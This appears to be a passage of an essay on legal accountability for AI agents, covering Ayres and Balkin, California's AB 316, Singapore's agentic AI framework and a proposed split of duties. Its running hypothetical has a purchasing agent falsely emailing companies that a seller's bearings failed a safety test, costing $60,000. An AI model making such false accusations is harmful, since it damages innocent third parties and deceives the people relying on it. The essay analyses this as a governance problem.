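Security research provides the best argument for regulating more than the model. Otsuka and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant instructions in an agent, steal its credentials or abuse its tools without changing the model. They assign separate identities to the model, the agent configured on top of it, the running process and the authority delegated to it. A model card, a developer's description of a model, doesn't even prove that a company is running that model.

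Testing models is not enough on its own, but it is still necessary. When 10,000 agents share the same weights, finding a fault once in the weights takes far less work than finding it separately in each agent.

### Humans as the real parties

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, the legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that what matters is which people have to take care. Balkin holds more broadly that law need only allocate rights and duties among human beings, a view that Arbel and colleagues dispute. Ayres and Balkin describe technology as a relationship between groups of people, some of whom use it in ways that affect others. They write that humans, and the companies they run, are always "the real parties in interest".

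Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. If software has no intentions, a company might escape liability by using an AI agent to do what its employees couldn't lawfully do. Ayres and Balkin propose two ways to prevent this. A court could presume that an AI program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it could disregard intention and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. Where the law requires more than reasonable care from a human, as it does from a fiduciary managing a client's affairs, a company that used AI instead would have to meet the same higher standard.

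The law often considers a person's actual state of mind to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that a defendant accused of making online threats understood they were frightening people. A looser test might have deterred others from lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend this protection to software, which has no liberty to lose and can't be deterred from speaking by fear.

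Some proposals would divide duties along the supply chain. When a chatbot falsely accuses a real person of a crime, one company may have trained the model, another fine-tuned it and a third offered it to the public. Each company's duty to the victim would depend on its role. Designers would have to choose training data carefully, test and filter the system, and keep updating it as new problems appeared. Users would have to take reasonable steps to check the accusation before publishing it.

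Rules for developers, models or deployers still work when an agent changes. Suppose that on 4 September, two days after the model swap, the purchasing agent emails several companies and falsely says that a seller's bearings failed a safety test. The seller loses $60,000 in orders. A court could ask whether the developer had tested the model for false statements, whether the provider had tried it with the old memory, and whether the manufacturer should have reviewed such emails. The court could answer these questions without deciding whether the agent is still the one that started work in March.

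Gervais and Nay (2026) develop a related approach in *The Phantom Agent*, with a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. They conclude that attributing conduct this way serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without making AI systems legal persons.

Arbel and colleagues' main reply is that human liability deters too little when nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this, because they want the law to influence the decision to use AI in the first place. As long as it can afford to pay, a manufacturer that is liable for its agent's wrongs regardless of fault has a reason to give the agent fewer powers, even when it can't predict a particular wrong.

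Finding the responsible person is a harder problem. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who also thinks legal personhood is unnecessary. Rajagopalan notes that for two thousand years the law has dealt with nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to Hindu idols, through human officeholders it could locate, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes acts without an identifiable human in that role. Ayres and Balkin explain who should be responsible but not how an injured stranger would find that person. Supporters of agent-level rules are right about this problem, although solving it requires only thin identity.

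### California's ban on blaming the AI

California put part of this view into law with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts explains that it removes a defence some AI developers had tried to use. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, labour unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes by 78 votes to 0.

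The text, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and it bars the defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines AI as machine-based systems with varying levels of autonomy that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs. The definition has no compute threshold, so the law covers the purchasing agent whatever it has learned and whichever model it runs on.

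The seller of the bearings could therefore sue in California without arguing about whether the agent acted by itself. But the section doesn't create a new ground for a claim, so the seller would still have to prove that the manufacturer broke some other legal rule. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* would also let the manufacturer present evidence that the email didn't cause the lost orders, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the provider was partly to blame. The provider could then blame the developer, which would bring back the many-hands problem.

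A manufacturer forbidden to argue that the agent acted on its own may still be able to make part of that argument through foreseeability, by saying that nobody could have predicted what 400 lessons would lead a new model to write. A company that had never looked at the memory could say this sincerely. Courts can prevent this by deciding that a reasonable company would have looked, and dated copies of the memory would help them judge what it would have found.

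The best objection from supporters of agent-level regulation is that AB 316 has no effect until somebody sues a defendant they can name. That objection is decisive if the email came from an anonymous account, but if it came from the manufacturer's own address, the seller would learn almost nothing new from a register of agents.

### Singapore's accountable organisations

Singapore puts the main burden on deployers, through guidance rather than law. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and last updated it in June, to version 1.5. The framework holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It advises deployers to set out each supplier's duties on matters such as security and data in contracts, and to reconsider whether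 the risk is acceptable if the contracts leave gaps.

One of the framework's case studies describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

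The framework makes organisations accountable, but much of its advice is about individual agents. Each agent should have a unique identity that it can prove cryptographically, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and a central system should keep track of every agent. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access codes. A manufacturer that can't tell its agents apart will struggle to hold a particular manager accountable for each one.

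The framework also recommends reviewing an agent after certain changes, such as a new model or a modified tool, which would include the purchasing agent's payment tool. Its examples don't include a growing memory, so the 400 lessons might prompt a review only if the agent's performance fell or its behaviour became strange.

Members of parliament have pressed the government on enforcement. In May, Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the framework into binding rules for high-risk sectors. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that it would keep monitoring how companies used agents. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care deployers had to meet. MDDI repeated that organisations were accountable but didn't specify a standard. After the OpenAI breach in Australia, a minister told parliament that existing regulations applied to agents and that the government was reviewing how to strengthen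 them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*).

AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that Tin Pei Ling, another member, used the debate on 4 November to propose a registry where outsiders could verify an agent's identity and authority. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aims but wanted to build on emerging standards before deciding whether a national registry was necessary. Lau said, "Agents can act for us, but they cannot answer for us." GovTech, the government's technology agency, is developing an internal registry that links public agencies' AI agents to the officers responsible for them.

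The framework's main weakness, which Tin's proposal exposes, is that a seller can't consult a manufacturer's private list of agents. The framework is also voluntary, so the manufacturer might not have such a list. But these are reasons to make deployers' records compulsory and let outsiders check a few facts in them, not to move responsibility from the manufacturer to its agent.

### Dividing the duties

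Regulators can use these units together if each party's duties cover things it can see and change. In the purchasing agent example, the duties might be divided as follows.

| Unit | Duty | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Report dangerous abilities and serious incidents, including those in internal tests | One customer's new tool or lessons need no report |
| Model | The developer tests it before release and tells providers about known faults | The developer tests the replacement model before 2 September |
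| Provider's product | The provider records the model version and keeps dated copies of each agent's memory | The provider warns the manufacturer about the swap and tries the new model with the old memory |
| Deployer | Pay outsiders whom the agent wrongfully harms, and name a manager for each agent | The manager approves the payment tool before the agent can use it |
| Agent | The deployer attaches an identifier when the agent deals with other businesses | The identifier stays the same after the swap |

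The seller would use the identifier on the email of 4 September to find the manufacturer, which would pay the $60,000. The provider's copies would help show whether an old lesson or the new model had produced the false claim. If the provider had skipped its test, the manufacturer could recover some of the money from it. If the model was at fault, the provider would tell the developer, which could correct it for other customers.

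Some of these duties would overlap if legislators weren't careful. If the developer, the provider and the manufacturer were each liable to the seller for the whole loss, all three might insure against the loss from the same email. Making the manufacturer pay first would avoid some of this duplicate insurance, because the seller would need to sue only one company and the others would need to insure only their own share.

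Regulating any of these units also draws on the same limited supply of inspectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that governments have little technical expertise to spare, which favours using it on a few large developers and their models. Courts could deal with most disputes involving providers and deployers, and an identifier that shows only whose agent acted needs no examiner. The drawback is that nobody independent would test the purchasing agent's memory before it caused harm. If the agent controlled something more dangerous than orders for bearings, such as a hospital's drug orders, a government might decide to pay for that test as well.
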